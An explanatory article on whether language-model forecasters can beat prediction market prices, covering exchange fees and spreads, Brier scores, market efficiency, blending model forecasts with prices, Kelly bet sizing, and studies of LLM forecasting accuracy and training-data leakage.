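# Can language models with broad knowledge beat prediction market prices?

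## How prediction markets work and how forecasts are scored

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The usual contract pays one dollar if an event happens, such as a party winning the Senate, and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 41 cents, people read that price as a 41% chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to sell, which pushes it down. The price therefore combines what many traders know, and other forecasters find it hard to improve on.

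Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have broad knowledge of a different kind, because their developers train them on an enormous share of what people have written. Beating market prices with that knowledge could mean three separate things. A model might be more accurate than the price, meaning that its probabilities are closer to what happens. It might add information to the price, so that a mix of the two is more accurate than the price alone, even if the model is less accurate than the price. Or it might make money, after costs, for a trader who follows it.

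### One trade, with its costs

Each contract has a Yes side and a No side. Someone who buys Yes at 41 cents and someone who buys No at 59 cents together put up a dollar, and whoever is right collects it. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two big real-money exchanges, match buyers and sellers through an order book, a public list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. The bid is the highest price someone is offering to pay for Yes, and the ask is the lowest price at which someone is offering to sell it. The market has no single price because there is a gap between the two, called the spread. If the bid is 39 cents and the ask is 41, the spread is two cents.

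Researchers usually treat the midpoint between the bid and the ask, here 40 cents, as the probability. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026), by the head of the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, did this for several thousand markets on the two exchanges. But a trader who wants to buy the contract immediately has to pay the ask of 41 cents, plus the exchange's fee.

According to Allium's *Kalshi Fees*, Kalshi's general fee is 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent, where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. Some products have their own fee schedules. Before rounding, the general fee per contract is highest at a price of 50 cents, where it is 1.75 cents, and it shrinks as the price approaches $0 or $1.

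Now take a forecaster who believes the chance is 46% and buys 100 contracts at 41 cents. The contracts cost $41.00. The fee works out at a little over $1.69, which Kalshi rounds up to $1.70, so the whole outlay is $42.70. If the event happens, the forecaster collects $100 and is $57.30 ahead. If it does not, the $42.70 is gone. The average result over many such trades depends on the true chance, whatever the forecaster believed:

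| True chance | Average payout | Average profit at Kalshi's fee | Average profit at Polymarket's fee for politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | $46.00 | $3.30 | $4.03 |
| 43% | $43.00 | $0.30 | $1.03 |
| 41% | $41.00 | −$1.70 | −$0.97 |

The last column uses the same curve but replaces 0.07 with 0.04, the rate that the comparison site Prediction Hunt gives for political markets on Polymarket.

On Kalshi, a contract priced at 41 cents costs 42.7 cents with the fee, so the trade breaks even if the true chance is 42.7%. If a forecaster's estimate of 46% is correct, the expected profit is 7.7% of the outlay. If the true chance is only 43%, the contract is still underpriced, but the expected profit on 100 contracts is just 30 cents on $42.70. On a single contract, the expected profit at 43% is zero, because the fee rounds up from 1.7 cents to 2.

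A trader can avoid part of the cost by posting a bid at 40 cents and waiting for someone to accept it. Exchanges call the trader who posts an offer the maker and the trader who accepts it the taker. In markets where Kalshi charges makers, their fee is a quarter of the taker's, according to the data site Oddpool. But nobody may accept the bid, or the people who do may have seen news that the maker has not.

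Liquidity, meaning how much someone can trade without moving the price much, limits the profit further. Suppose the order book offers 100 contracts at 41 cents, 300 at 43 and 600 at 45, and the true chance is 46%. The first 100 earn $3.30 on average, as before, and the next 300 earn $3.85 in total. The last 600 lose $4.40, because 45 cents plus the fee is more than 46 cents. A trader does best to stop at 400 contracts, for an expected profit of $7.15. Buying all 1,000 would reduce that to $2.75, less than the first 100 earn alone. An edge, meaning an advantage over the price that would earn money on average, may therefore be worth only a few dollars.

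Many markets are thinly traded. In the Asterisk analysis, the median market tracking a risk, such as a military strike or a bank failure, had seen $82,000 of trading over its whole life. For markets on indicators such as inflation and recession, the median had dropped to $13,000 by the end of 2025. The amount on offer at any one moment would be far less than these totals.

### Exchanges, play money, polls of forecasters and bookmakers

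Kalshi is a federally regulated American exchange that trades in dollars. According to River Markets, sports made up about 87% of the $39.7 billion traded there in the year to February 2026. Polymarket also uses real money, and the Asterisk analysis found over 80% of its volume in sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections. Polymarket charged no trading fees for most of its history, but on March 30, 2026, it introduced a full schedule with rates that vary by subject, so a trading record from before that date overstates what the same trades would earn now. The *Trading Fee Schedule* for its separate American exchange, Polymarket US, lists a much lower taker fee of 0.10% of the sum paid, or about 4 cents on the trade above. A late August comparison of the American platforms by the trade publication InGame (2026) found Polymarket the cheapest regulated exchange for most trade sizes and Kalshi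 relatively expensive for contracts between 30 and 70 cents, where most trading takes place.

Manifold works like an exchange but uses play money, and its users can create markets on anything. A model that multiplies its balance there has outperformed other traders, but this doesn't show that anyone would have bet real money against it at those prices.

Metaculus has no trading, so it has no ask prices or fees. Users enter probabilities, which the site combines into a "community prediction." Outscoring this crowd forecast is an achievement for a bot, but it is not the same as beating a market price.

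A bookmaker sets the odds, takes the other side of the bet, and builds its charge into the odds. On an even match, it might offer decimal odds of 1.91 on each side, so a winning $1 stake returns $1.91. The implied probability of each side is 1 ÷ 1.91, or 52.4%, and the two add up to 104.7%. The excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin. Someone who bets on such a match with no special knowledge loses about 4.5 cents per dollar staked, on average. A few exchanges also build their charge into the price. On ForecastEx, a Yes and a No together cost $1.01 and pay back $1, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Fees*. A researcher comparing a model's accuracy with a bookmaker's odds first has to remove the margin, usually by scaling the probabilities down until they add up to 100%, but has to leave it in when calculating a bettor's profit.

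### Brier scores and calibration

Accuracy needs a measure of its own, and the most common one is the Brier score. Code each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between that and the forecast probability, square it, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Here is a forecaster set against a market price on three invented questions:

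| Event | Happened? | Forecaster | Squared gap | Price | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cut in March | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Strike ends by June | No | 60% | 0.36 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Bill passes this year | No | 20% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | 0.137 | | 0.127 |

The forecaster was closer on two of the three events but still has the worse score, because squaring gives extra weight to a large miss. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe (Levy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*).

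Small differences in Brier score can correspond to substantial returns. In the earlier example of a contract priced at 41 cents with a true chance of 46%, the forecast of 46% has an expected score of 0.2484 and the price has an expected score of 0.2509. The difference of 0.0025 is the square of the five-point gap, and it corresponds to the 7.7% return after fees. Such a small difference is hard to detect because luck affects the score on any one question much more than skill does. The forecaster does better than the price by 0.0565 if the event happens and worse by 0.0435 if it does not. By the usual rule of thumb of two standard errors, it would take about 1,600 independent questions like this one to distinguish the forecaster from the price. A test on a few dozen events can only detect much larger differences.

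Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability happen, and likewise at every other probability. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, and achieving it is easier than it sounds. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) gives the example of a market that puts every team's chance of winning at 50% in every match. Half of all teams win, so the market is perfectly calibrated, but its prices give no information about who will win. A second market gives one team a 100% chance in each match and is wrong in 1% of matches. Its calibration is slightly worse, because some of the events it prices at 100% don't happen, but its Brier score is better, at 0.01 compared with 0.25 for the first market.

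The Brier score equals the uncertainty of the events as a group, minus the forecaster's resolution, plus a penalty for poor calibration. Uncertainty is 0.25 for events that happen half the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. The market stuck at 50% has no penalty and no resolution, so it scores 0.25. The bolder market has a penalty of 0.0001 and a resolution of 0.2401, so it scores 0.01.

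### How good the prices are

In a 1970 review of research on stock prices, the economist Eugene Fama called a market efficient if its prices fully reflect the available information. He distinguished three versions of the claim, in which the available information is past prices only, everything public, or private information as well. The second version is the relevant one for language models, since most of what they have read is public. If a prediction market is efficient in that sense, trading on public information will not earn a profit on average.

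Because trading has costs, a price can be efficient without being exact. In the example above, buying Yes is profitable on average only if the true chance is above 42.7%, and buying No at 61 cents plus its fee is profitable only if the true chance is below about 37.3%. Between those two values, nobody can expect to profit at the posted offers, even though the midpoint of 40% can be wrong by more than two points. A model's forecasts might be more accurate than the midpoint throughout that range, and get a better Brier score, without making any money.

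The broadest check on real prices is a study by Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer and colleagues (PNAS, October 2026; preprint *The knowability of the future*). It covers about one million settled contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, in twelve subject areas and with horizons from hours to years. Overall calibration was high, meaning that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. This held across platforms and many of the subjects and, according to the preprint, even early in a question's life, when information was scarce. According to the journal abstract, however, finer analyses revealed "systematic tendencies toward over- or underestimation in highly consequential areas."

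The study does not show that market prices are literally unbeatable, although the economist Tabarrok (2026) greeted its overall result with the words "Can't beat that" in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. An average over a million questions can hide errors that cancel out, for example if prices run five points too high on one subject and five points too low on another. Even prices without such errors can leave room for improvement. Suppose 100 contracts all cost 40 cents and 40 of them pay out, so calibration is perfect, but a well-informed forecaster can tell that half have a 60% chance of paying out and the other half 20%. The price has a Brier score of 0.24, while the forecaster can expect 0.20. The forecaster could also make money on both groups by buying the first and selling the second. A calibration study cannot detect this advantage because it does not compare the price with another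 forecast of the same event.

Studies that make this comparison give mixed results, which depend largely on the subject. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) found Kalshi's markets on the next day's high temperature more accurate than the best single public forecast in six of seven American cities. Across all the cities, the markets' typical error was about 10% smaller by the end of the first hour of trading. For economic statistics, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper quoted in The Capital Spectator's *New Research Highlights Value Of Forecasts From Betting Markets* found Kalshi's forecasts "comparable" to established surveys of professionals.

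For infectious disease, however, prediction markets have been less accurate than simple baselines (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026, *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*). The paper points out that traders are self-selected and mostly lack training in epidemiology. The Asterisk analysis gives an example from Kalshi's first year, when its weekly COVID markets averaged only $8,000 of trading. A week before the Omicron variant hit, a contract on German cases passing 35,000 was priced at 3%, and cases did pass that number.

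A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that prediction markets did no better than statistical forecasts built on polls for most of the 2026 midterm campaign, and pulled ahead only as election day approached and the polls became outdated. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the company's own human forecasters did better than the market across 16 races. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether election models have an edge over the market, by calculating how much a trader would earn by trusting a model's forecasts and betting accordingly. No model beat the market on the headline contract, but some beat it convincingly on less visible races.

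There is only limited evidence that prices are more accurate in markets where more money trades. In the Asterisk analysis, higher volume was associated with better accuracy among markets that ran for 90 days or more, but those were only about a quarter of the sample. Among shorter markets, the relationship was not statistically significant. One possible explanation given in the analysis is that the busiest markets are often the most entertaining ones and attract less informed traders.

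### What a language-model forecaster consists of

An AI forecasting system is built around a general-purpose language model, which knows little or nothing about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Since most questions depend on recent news, developers usually let the model search for it. They also add a scaffold, which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes as a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts and tools. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a typical system: the model searches news sources and makes several forecasts of the same event, a supervising model reconciles them, and a statistical step corrects for biases common in language models. This system did worse than market prices on its own, but a blend of the two did better than the prices alone. Researchers can test a model quickly by asking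 it about events that happened after its cutoff but have already been settled, which is called a backtest. A model with free access to the web may find the result, a problem called leakage. To address this, Levy gave the model a tool that showed Wikipedia articles only as they stood on or before the date of the simulated forecast.

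## Why broad knowledge might or might not give an edge

Most of what a language model has read was available to traders too. Suppose a model concludes from polls and past elections that a candidate has a 46% chance of winning, while the contract sells for 41 cents. If traders had drawn the same conclusion, they would have bought the contract until it cost about 46 cents. Either traders haven't studied this evidence, or they have and found a reason to disagree. In a busy market, the second is usually more likely.

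### Why a willing seller is bad news

Someone also has to take the other side of the trade, and that person may know more. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, begin with a grain trader who gets a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and must decide whether to speculate on it or assume that futures prices already reflect it. They prove that, under certain conditions, he cannot find a profitable trade, because another trader's willingness to accept the deal is evidence that it is bad for the grain trader.

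They illustrate the reasoning with a bet at even money. The evidence about an event can be in one of five states, and each trader can only partly tell which:

| State | Probability of this state | Chance of the event | Buyer can tell it is | Seller can tell it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
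| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The buyer wins a dollar if the event happens, and the seller wins a dollar if it does not. Suppose the true state is 3. The buyer knows only that it is 3 or 4, and so puts the chance of the event at two thirds. The seller knows only that it is 2 or 3, and so puts the chance at one third. Both expect to profit from the bet, and if they are naive, both accept it.

Each trader can also learn from the other's willingness to bet. A seller in state 1 would refuse, because the event is 80% likely. So a buyer who knows the state is 1 or 2 can infer from a willing seller that it is 2. The chance is then only 25%, and the buyer should refuse. Likewise, a buyer in state 5 would refuse, so a seller who knows the state is 4 or 5 should take a willing buyer as a sign of state 4, and refuse. The remaining buyer knows the state is 3 or 4. The seller would refuse in state 4,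 so a willing seller means state 3, where the chance is 50% and the expected profit is zero, and anyone even slightly averse to risk would turn the bet down.

The theorem assumes that nobody has another reason to trade (such as a need for insurance), that everyone agrees on how to interpret the evidence, and that everyone knows everyone else is reasoning this way. Real markets do not meet these conditions. People bet because they enjoy it or want to back their side, and many of them lose. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups Kalshi traders by their number of trades. Those who traded only once lost 55.9% of the money they traded, after fees, while those with more than 5,000 trades gained 1.5%. The heavy traders were only 0.2% of users but accounted for 78.7% of the dollar volume.

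So a well-informed newcomer could profit from traders who lose, but most of the money they would be trading against belongs to people who have been winning. Polymarket looks similar. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) cites research finding that the top 1% of Polymarket's profitable users take 76.5% of the profits, and that a small minority of skilled accounts drives the accuracy of its prices.

### Why some error has to remain

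Prices cannot contain all available information if gathering it costs money, because nobody could then earn anything by gathering it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this problem. Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. They can pay to learn part of the risky asset's return, but nobody can learn the rest. Informed traders push the price up when the news is good, so other traders can infer some of that information from the price. They cannot infer all of it, because the asset's supply also varies at random and a high price may only reflect short supply. Traders keep paying for information until it is worth no more than it costs.

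At that point, the share of the information that is missing from the price is

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the price and the information, c is the cost of the information, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the part of the return that traders can learn about divided by the variance of the part they cannot. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, the price fails to reflect about 10.5% of the information. Halving the cost reduces this to about 5.1%. Grossman and Stiglitz proved the result only for one convenient case, with normally distributed returns and a particular attitude to risk, but the reasoning applies more widely. In a prediction market, people who trade for fun or out of loyalty have the same effect as the random supply in the model.

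By this argument, traders can earn a return on research, but the return may only cover its cost. A language model makes the research much cheaper, so its first users may have an edge over prices set by people who had not read the documents. As more traders use similar models, prices will come to reflect what the models can find, and the edge should shrink. A model that would have beaten prices a few years ago may therefore not beat today's prices.

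### Where a widely read model could find errors

A language model might have an edge in small markets, because few people will spend an afternoon researching a contract that might earn them a few dollars, but a program can check thousands of them. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites an experiment on Manifold in which randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks, with larger effects in markets that had fewer traders and less volume. Manifold uses play money, which may have made people slower to correct the prices. On a real-money exchange, low trading volume lets errors last longer, but it also limits how much anyone can earn from them.

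The paper's own finding is that online markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. If someone opens a market on whether they will finish a novel by December, traders may give too much weight to the person's plans. A model could start from the base rate, meaning how often such plans fail, which is the kind of thing broad reading teaches.

Knowledge of several fields might also help a trader see how one market bears on another. *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets* (2025) describes AI agents that look for logical links between contracts that Kalshi lists separately, which could show where two prices are inconsistent. In *LLM as a Risk Manager* (2026), researchers used a statistical test to find pairs of Kalshi economics markets in which past moves in one seemed to predict the other. Many such patterns are coincidences, so they had a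 language model rank the pairs by how plausibly an economic mechanism could link them. The share of winning trades rose from 51.4% to 54.5%. The model helped by filtering out bad trades and did not have to forecast any event better than the market.

Some errors come from the wording of contracts. One contract on a ceasefire might pay out when the two sides announce it, and another only when they sign it. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, studied equivalent contracts with different prices, which offer a profit to anyone who buys the cheaper one and sells the other. Similar wording was a useful clue but didn't establish that two contracts were equivalent, so Gebele and Matthes also had to check cutoff times, the body that decides the outcome, dispute procedures and any conditions. Language models are well suited to this tedious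 reading, but missing a single clause can turn a seemingly riskless trade into a losing one.

A model can also gain an edge by reacting quickly to news. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet at the old odds. A model that reads a court ruling seconds after its release is in a similar position until other traders withdraw their offers. But broad knowledge contributes only a little to this advantage, and the highest-volume traders on Kalshi probably use algorithms too.

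Finally, traders have biases that a model might correct. The best known is the favorite–longshot bias, in which people pay too much for unlikely outcomes. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million trades on Polymarket. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, and purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar.

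This is fragile evidence that selling longshots is profitable. The confidence interval for the 19.3-cent estimate includes zero. Longshots lose 6.3 cents per dollar when each contract counts equally, but gain 4.1 cents when related contracts are grouped so that each event, such as an election or match, counts once. The pattern is robust in politics and cryptocurrency and absent in sports. The returns also exclude fees. At Polymarket's current rate for politics, the fee on a 95-cent contract is about 0.2 cents per dollar, roughly a quarter of the average gain on favorites.

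*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that even within sports, calibration varies with the time left before a contract expires. A model that has only learned that "longshots are overpriced" could easily bet in the wrong direction.

### Three standards for beating a price

Accuracy, added information and profit each need a different test. To compare accuracy fairly, researchers have to use Brier scores on the same questions, with the forecast and the price taken at the same moment. To show that a model adds information, they have to fix the weights for combining its forecast with the price beforehand, then score the combination on new questions. To show a profit, they have to subtract the spread and fees and assume only trades of the size the market actually offered.

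In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) measure accuracy relative to the price with an "Alpha Score", the price's Brier score minus the forecaster's. If the price is 60%, the forecast is 80% and the event happens, the score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. A forecaster who copies the price always gets zero. They calculate that it takes about 350 settled questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02. They prefer this measure to trading profit because profit also depends on timing, bet size and the trader's risk tolerance.

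A forecaster with a positive expected Alpha Score adds information by definition, since a blend can give that forecaster all the weight, but a forecaster with a negative expected score may add information too.

### How a less accurate model can improve the price

The market's error is the gap between its price and the true chance, and the model's error is the same gap for its forecast. In a hypothetical case, both errors average zero. The market's errors have a variance of 0.010, so it is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, while the model's have a variance of 0.020, so it is typically wrong by 14. The errors have a correlation of 0.2, so the market and the model mostly go wrong on different questions.

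If a blend gives the model a weight of w and the price a weight of 1 − w, the variance of its error is

V = (1 − w)² × 0.010 + w² × 0.020 + 2w(1 − w) × C

where C is the covariance of the errors, equal to 0.2 × √(0.010 × 0.020), or 0.00283. To find the best weight, set the derivative of V with respect to w to zero and solve:

w = (0.010 − C) / (0.010 + 0.020 − 2C) = 0.00717 / 0.02434 ≈ 0.29

With this weight, the variance is about 0.0079, and the blend is typically wrong by 8.9 points. A model that is clearly worse than the market has made the forecast better. How much it helps depends on the correlation:

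| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Variance of the blend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.0067 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.0079 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.0095 |
| 0.71 | 0 | 0.0100 |

The best weight on the model falls to zero when C equals the market's variance of 0.010, at a correlation of √(0.010 / 0.020), or 0.71. A model that takes the price and adds random noise with a variance of 0.010 has this correlation, and combining it with the price doesn't improve the forecast. Above 0.71 the best weight is negative, because the model tends to exaggerate the market's mistakes.

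Developers who show a model the market price will usually make its forecasts more accurate, but they also make its errors more like the market's, so the model may add less to the price. In *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, Hubáček and Šír (2020) recommend training a model to have errors unlike the market's, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate. They prove that, ignoring the spread, a trader can profit with a model that is less accurate than the price, provided that the market is not fully efficient. This is possible because the trader can choose which prices to accept, while whoever quotes the prices has to quote them on everything.

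Nobody can observe the true chance of an event, so forecasters use questions that have already settled to estimate how much weight to give a model's forecast when combining it with the market price. Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster received a positive weight in such a combination, even though it was less accurate than the market.

### From information to profit

The earlier contract has a bid of 39 cents and an ask of 41, so its midpoint is 40%. If the model forecasts 50% and its weight is 0.29, the blended forecast is about 43%. Buying at the ask costs 42.7 cents with Kalshi's fee, so a ten-point disagreement gives an expected profit of about a quarter of a cent. The trade is worthwhile only if the disagreement is larger than the cost above the midpoint divided by the weight, or 2.7 / 0.29, a little over nine points.

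In sports betting, forecasts can add information to the market's and still lose money. *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds* describes a 2009 study by Spann and Skiera in which a betting market predicted the correct winner 53.69% of the time. Combining the market with tipsters' forecasts raised this to 56.52%, but the bookmaker's margin was so large that betting on the combined forecasts lost 9.08%.

A trader who skips the blending step can do much worse. Data Golf, a golf forecasting site, describes a model that uses only golfers' past performance at a particular course. It gives one player a chance above 70% when his real chance is 40%. A trader using this model alone would bet on him at almost any odds. If the best blend, based on past results, gives the model only 5% of the weight, the combined forecast is 39%. The odds imply 40% with the bookmaker's margin included, so a trader using the blend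 would not bet.

Profit also depends on the size of the bets. Kelly pointed out that a gambler with an advantage maximizes his expected wealth by betting everything each time, and is then almost certain to go broke. He proposed maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth instead, which gives the fastest long-run growth. For a Yes contract, the resulting stake as a share of the trader's bankroll is

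(forecast − price) / (1 − price)

so a forecast of 60% on a 50-cent contract means staking 20%.

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give a formula for how fast the bankroll grows when the forecast may be wrong. Without fees, the expected log growth per bet is

D(truth, price) − D(truth, forecast)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another. For a yes-or-no event with true chance t, it is D(t, q) = t ln(t/q) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − q)).

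A trader who divides the whole bankroll between Yes and No in proportion to the forecast ends up with the Kelly stake, because the two holdings partly cancel. The bankroll is multiplied by forecast / price if the event happens and by (1 − forecast) / (1 − price) if it doesn't. The formula is the average of the logarithms of these two factors, weighted by the true probabilities.

Suppose that the true chance is 60% and the price is 50 cents, so D(truth, price) is 0.020. For a forecast of 65%, D(truth, forecast) is 0.005, and the bankroll grows by about 0.015 per bet. For a forecast of 72%, it is 0.033, and the bankroll shrinks by about 0.013. Over 100 bets, of which 60 win, the difference is large:

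| Forecast and stake | Share staked | Log growth per bet | Bankroll after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, full Kelly | 20% | 0.020 | 7.5 times the start |
| 65%, full Kelly | 30% | 0.015 | 4.4 times |
| 72%, full Kelly | 44% | −0.013 | 0.27 times |
| 72%, half Kelly | 22% | 0.020 | 7.3 times |
| 72%, blended with the price to 56%, full Kelly | 12% | 0.017 | 5.4 times |

The 72% forecast correctly implied that the contract was underpriced. A trader who staked one dollar on each such contract would have made an average of 20 cents per contract, so the losses come entirely from betting too much.

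A trader whose forecast is closer to the truth than the price can still lose money. Suppose the true chance is 60% and the price is 50 cents. A forecast of 69.7% is off by 9.7 points and the market by 10, so the forecast has the better expected Brier score. Yet full Kelly betting on it slowly shrinks the bankroll in the long run, because the bankroll's growth depends on the logarithmic score, which ranks the market ahead of the forecast. Fees make the problem worse. If a contract costs 42.7 cents including the fee, a full Kelly trader who believes the chance is 46% stakes about 5.8% of the bankroll. If the chance is really 43%, each trade has a small positive expected profit, but the bankroll shrinks by about 0.2% per bet in the long run.

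Knowing the formula does not protect anyone from this, and every language model that Grady and colleagues tested on a season of football betting lost money on average. They describe how Bill Benter, who used a computer model to bet on horse races in Hong Kong, dealt with the problem. He combined the model's probabilities with those implied by the public odds, to reduce the model's bias and find the horses that were really underpriced. He staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount in case his estimates were wrong, and he also had to limit his bets because his own money moved the odds against him.

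## Forecasting from stored knowledge alone

The most direct way to test how well a model forecasts from what it learned in training is to ask it for a probability without letting it search for news. The model then has no later information, so a fair comparison needs a market price from around its knowledge cutoff. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) made this comparison on Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

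### Fifteen models against Manifold

Douven's main test used 208 yes-or-no questions that each had at least 75 traders and resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. About half resolved Yes. The 15 models ranged from small ones that run on a personal computer to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Douven prompted them to think briefly, use only their training knowledge without searching the internet, and finish with a probability.

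Douven compared the model's forecast on each question with the market price at the time of the last bet before the model's cutoff. If nobody had bet by then, Douven used the market's opening price, which is 50% by default. Using the closing price would have been unfair to the model, because that price reflects news from after the cutoff. If a model's knowledge ends in September 2024, for example, traders on an election question would also have seen the October polls.

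| Forecaster | Cutoff, according to Douven | Brier score | Brier score of the price at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | September 2024 | 0.328 | 0.204 |
| GPT-5.4 | September 2024 | 0.347 | 0.204 |
| DeepSeek-chat | November 2024 | 0.361 | 0.165 |
| Gemini Flash | January 2025 | 0.286 | 0.142 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.273 | 0.132 |
| Average of all 15 models | August 2025 (the latest) | 0.266 | 0.132 |

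The market price beat every model, and the models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the price's. The average and every single model did worse than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25.

The comparisons with August 2025 prices are the least informative, because about 156 of the 208 questions had settled by then and their "price at the cutoff" is just the closing price. The GPT models give a better test, since only 27 questions had settled by September 2024, the cutoff Douven gives for them. That date may be wrong, because *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives August 2025 for GPT-5.4. If the later date is right, GPT-5.4 lost badly even to prices much older than its knowledge.

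Douven also scored the models on 94 questions that settled after September 1, 2025, later than every model's cutoff. The average of the 15 models scored 0.313 and was on the right side of 50% only 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A logistic regression that learned how much weight to give each model from 160 older questions did better, at 0.241. It gave nine models negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. The models' answers therefore contained some information, but even this combination barely beat forecasting 50% on every question.

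These results may understate what models can do from memory. Douven used a single prompt that discouraged long reasoning, and the models date from early 2026 or before.

### Polymarket and Kalshi questions

Two other studies used questions from real-money exchanges but compared the models with a constant forecast, equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes, rather than with market prices. That baseline is much easier to beat, and without a comparison with prices the studies cannot show that the models beat the market.

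Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions, with no search and no information beyond the question. On questions that settled from June 30, 2025 onward, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for a constant forecast. The larger of two Qwen models was about level with the constant forecast, and the smaller was worse.

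The study treats these questions as later than the Claude models' training cutoffs, but it lists cutoffs after June 30 for three of the four models, one as late as January 2026. Those three models' training data may have included some of the outcomes. The fourth, Opus 4.1, had the best score despite an estimated cutoff of March 2025, so memorized outcomes probably don't explain the whole improvement. Still, a trader would need to do far better than this constant, which assigns the same probability to near-certainties and longshots.

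In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 KalshiBench questions, which settled on Kalshi in October and November 2025. The models saw each question and its contract description but no search results. Forecasting 40% for every question would give a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, and the other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433.

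Those last four scores are probably wrong. Each model had to give a yes-or-no answer and then its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes." GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions, but 299 of its 300 confidence figures were above 50. It apparently reported confidence in whichever answer it had given, so the scoring counted a confident, correct "no" as a confident, wrong "yes." Three other models show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, and Claude hardly shows it.

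The study's evidence of overconfidence is stronger, because it is based on how often the yes-or-no answers were wrong. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 15% (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 32% (Qwen3) of the time, with Claude at 21%. A well-calibrated forecaster would be wrong less than 10% of the time, and the prompt had asked the models to be calibrated. Zhang and Stadie found more extreme overconfidence in Qwen3.5 on questions where the crowd was unsure. To correct its forecasts, they had to divide the log-odds by about eight, which turns a stated 90% into 57%.

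### How a memorized outcome passes for foresight

*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) points out that a model shown a Federal Reserve statement from 2021 can recall that inflation later rose instead of inferring it from the statement. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through the material a forecaster is given from leakage stored in the model itself. Researchers can remove the first kind by cleaning their data, but not the second.

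Even a vague memory of the outcome greatly reduces a model's error. Suppose a model without that memory would forecast 60% for an event that then happened, giving a squared error of 0.16. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 80%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.04. In general, moving the forecast a share w of the way to the outcome removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error, so a 30% move removes 51%.

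Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents about forecasting questions, except that one copy's documents had the outcomes removed. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 copies of it improved the score by 0.063. With 64 copies, the gain was about 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest. This is a particular problem for anyone trying to beat the market, because a model that has memorized surprising outcomes will appear to have predicted what the market missed.

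The usual check is to compare a model's results on questions that settled before and after its cutoff. In Douven's test, GPT-5.2 was right on 78% of questions that settled before its listed cutoff and 51% of later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% and 44%. On the 94 late questions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, while the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

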